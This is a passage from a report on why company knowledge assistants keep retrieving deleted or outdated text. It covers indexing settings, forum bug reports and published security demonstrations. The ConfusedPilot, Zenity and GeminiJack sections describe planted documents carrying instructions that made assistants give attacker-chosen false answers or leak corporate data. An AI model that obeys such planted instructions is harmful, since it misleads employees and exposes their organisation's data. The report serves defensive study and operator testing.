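Azure's rules have more exceptions. The operator has to set up the deletion policy before the indexer's first run. If the operator adds it later, documents deleted in the meantime stay in the index even after the indexer is reset, so Microsoft suggests building a new index. One version of the policy relies on a storage feature that keeps deleted files for a set time, and it doesn't work if the storage account also keeps old versions of files. An operator who wants to keep old versions can mark files for deletion with a custom label instead.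 Neither method works when one source file produces several index entries, so an operator who stores each chunk separately should test whether deleting a file removes its chunks from the index.

An index can also miss changes when files are moved or restored. In one type of Azure storage, renaming a folder doesn't update the timestamps of the files inside it, so the indexer skips them and the index keeps their old addresses. The indexer can also skip a deleted file that someone restores, because its timestamp may not change either. If the company restored the old "Remote work" page to correct the contractor's answer, the page could be back in storage but still missing from the index. In both cases, Microsoft recommends saving the file's metadata again, which updates the timestamp.

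How changes are tracked depends on the data source as well as the product. Microsoft's *Index data from Azure SQL Database* describes built-in change tracking that detects deleted rows, although the indexer can run at most once every five minutes. In Bedrock, newly synced text can take a few more minutes to become searchable in most types of vector store. AWS also lets operators "retain" embeddings in the vector store when they delete an entire data source.

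These differences affect when the split handbook would start to mislead contractors. With Bedrock, the old page would disappear at the first sync after the split. With Azure's file indexer and no deletion policy, the page could stay until someone rebuilt the index, so the answers might not change until months later.

### Reports of old text that stayed searchable

Customers have reported these problems on support forums. *Does deletion of a document in blob will delete the documents data* (lakshmi, May 2024) describes deleting a file from Azure storage, resetting the indexer and running it again. The assistant still answered from the deleted file. This matches Microsoft's documentation, since resetting an indexer doesn't remove files deleted before a policy was in place.

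Hlaing (2024), in *Azure Cognitive Search Still Indexes Deleted Blob*, reported setting up the deletion policy before the first run, as the instructions require, and still finding a deleted file in the search results. The indexer may have run too late, because it removes a document only if the storage system still holds the deleted file when it runs. A Microsoft employee, sudeshna (2024), described a similar problem with SQL databases, where deleted records stayed in the index after a customer had turned on change detection. The recommended fix was a different detection policy that can identify deleted rows.

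A deletion can also reach one stage of a pipeline but not the next. In *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, Greentree was testing an Azure set-up that created two indexes, the second of which held the finished chunks. Deleted files disappeared from the first index but not from the second, so someone who checked only the first would have concluded that the deletion had worked.

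In a LangChain forum post, *Record_Manager vectorStore*, a developer reported that the change record showed the latest updates while the vector store still contained the old documents. An auditor who relied on that record would have been wrong about what the assistant could retrieve. An operator can detect this mismatch by comparing the record with the hashes of the chunks in the index.

Some failures are easier to notice. The user post *AWS Bedrock Knowledge Base Incremental Sync Issues* includes a log of a sync that failed to update seven items of metadata and ended with the status "FAILED". An operator can set an alarm for that status. The failure could still affect answers until it is fixed, for example if the search uses a date in the metadata to filter out expired rules.

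None of these posts describes harm to someone who acted on an outdated answer. They were requests for technical help, and at least one was about a test system.

### Demonstrations on deployed assistants

In *ConfusedPilot*, security researchers RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) measured how long Copilot for Microsoft 365, which answers from a company's shared files, kept using deleted text. They deleted information and then asked the same question repeatedly until the answer changed.

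| Change | False information | Accurate information |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the whole document | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Removed the text but kept the document | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

These are average times from a staged test in 2024 with invented users. The orphaned chunks in the support posts lasted much longer than three minutes, because they stayed until someone intervened. But an answer given during those three minutes still linked to a file that no longer existed, so the reader couldn't check it.

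A false answer can also remain in the collection after the file it came from is deleted. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe how an employee might copy the answer into a new report, which the assistant could then retrieve for other people. The new report would list that honest employee as its author, so a record of authorship would identify the wrong person as the source of the false answer.

In the same study, the researchers first added a false sales report that contradicted a genuine one. Copilot presented both and linked to each, which would probably have made a manager suspicious. The attack succeeded only when the false report also included instructions for Copilot. This is somewhat reassuring about added documents, but not about in-place edits, which may leave an assistant with only the false version to show.

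The security company Zenity also tested Microsoft's Copilot. According to Habler and colleagues, Zenity showed that one crafted document was enough to make Copilot confidently give false answers chosen by the attacker. They list this under "real-world attack incidents", although it was a demonstration by researchers.

The best-known recent case is GeminiJack, a flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that the security company Noma reported in December 2025. Noma found that a planted document, email or calendar invitation could make the assistant disclose company information when an employee ran an ordinary search. The risk was more to private data than to the accuracy of answers. Google has since fixed the flaw, according to SC Media's *Google addresses 'GeminiJack' exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*.

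Accounts of GeminiJack differ on whether anyone was harmed. SC Media wrote that the flaw "could have enabled" theft, and SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* also described what attackers could have done. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* quotes Noma's stronger wording, that the flaw "allowed attackers to access and exfiltrate corporate data". Ticong (2025), in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI*, wrote that millions of users "were affected". Noma's finding establishes only that theft was possible, and users with accounts on the vulnerable service did not necessarily have data stolen.

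Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* examined an open-source support assistant that answers from documentation, code and public discussions. The assistant had no process for carrying deletions over to its index, so if a forum's moderators removed a false post after it had been imported, the post would stay in the index. The auditors rated this problem as high severity, mainly because the project was meant as an example for other developers. Companies that copied the design might therefore have the same problem.

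The auditors also found a bug in how Ask Astro combined comments from public discussions. The bug could make an outsider's text appear to come from the software's own staff, so a search for official statements would have treated it as official. The developers fixed the bug. Chunk provenance would not have revealed the false attribution if the pipeline had taken the author's name from the combined text.

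### Why these reports don't give a rate

A security researcher can stage an attack with invented documents on a test account and publish the result without exposing a client. The vendor gets a specific flaw to fix, and the researcher's company gets publicity for its products. There are fewer reasons to publish a maintenance failure. The evidence is usually in private documents, the mistake may embarrass the people who would have to report it, and the cause may be specific to one company's settings. Often nobody notices the failure, because the assistant's answer looks normal.

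Published cases therefore probably overrepresent attacks relative to ordinary mistakes. The support posts don't correct this, because they come only from people who noticed a problem and asked about it in public. LlamaIndex's *RAG Failure Mode Checklist* covers outdated copies, changed embedding settings and half-built indexes, which suggests that its developers consider these problems common enough to explain. But it is a troubleshooting guide and doesn't count cases.

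To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know both parts of a fraction:

rate of harm = changes that led to a harmful answer / all changes to the corpora studied

Estimating how often changes to a document collection cause harm requires counts of both the harmful changes and all changes. A demonstration provides one staged case of harm and a support post provides a possible case, but neither gives the total number of changes. Even the thousands of incidents behind OWASP's list of risks can't show how often changes cause harm without a count of the changes that didn't. A severe flaw may also go unexploited, while an ordinary indexing error causes wrong answers every day.

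Product documentation can't show how often organisations track changes either. It shows that an Azure customer can set up a deletion policy, but not how many have. Microsoft could count them from its own records. A survey of operators would be more informative if it asked about specific abilities instead of whether a company "tracks changes", such as whether staff can list yesterday's changes to the index, recover a chunk's wording from last month, and say when they last tested a deletion.

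Operators can run that last test themselves, using the method of RoyChowdhury and colleagues. The operator adds a harmless page containing a made-up word, waits until the assistant can answer a question about it, deletes the page, and keeps asking. If the word still appears in answers a week later, text from any other page that staff have deleted may still appear too.
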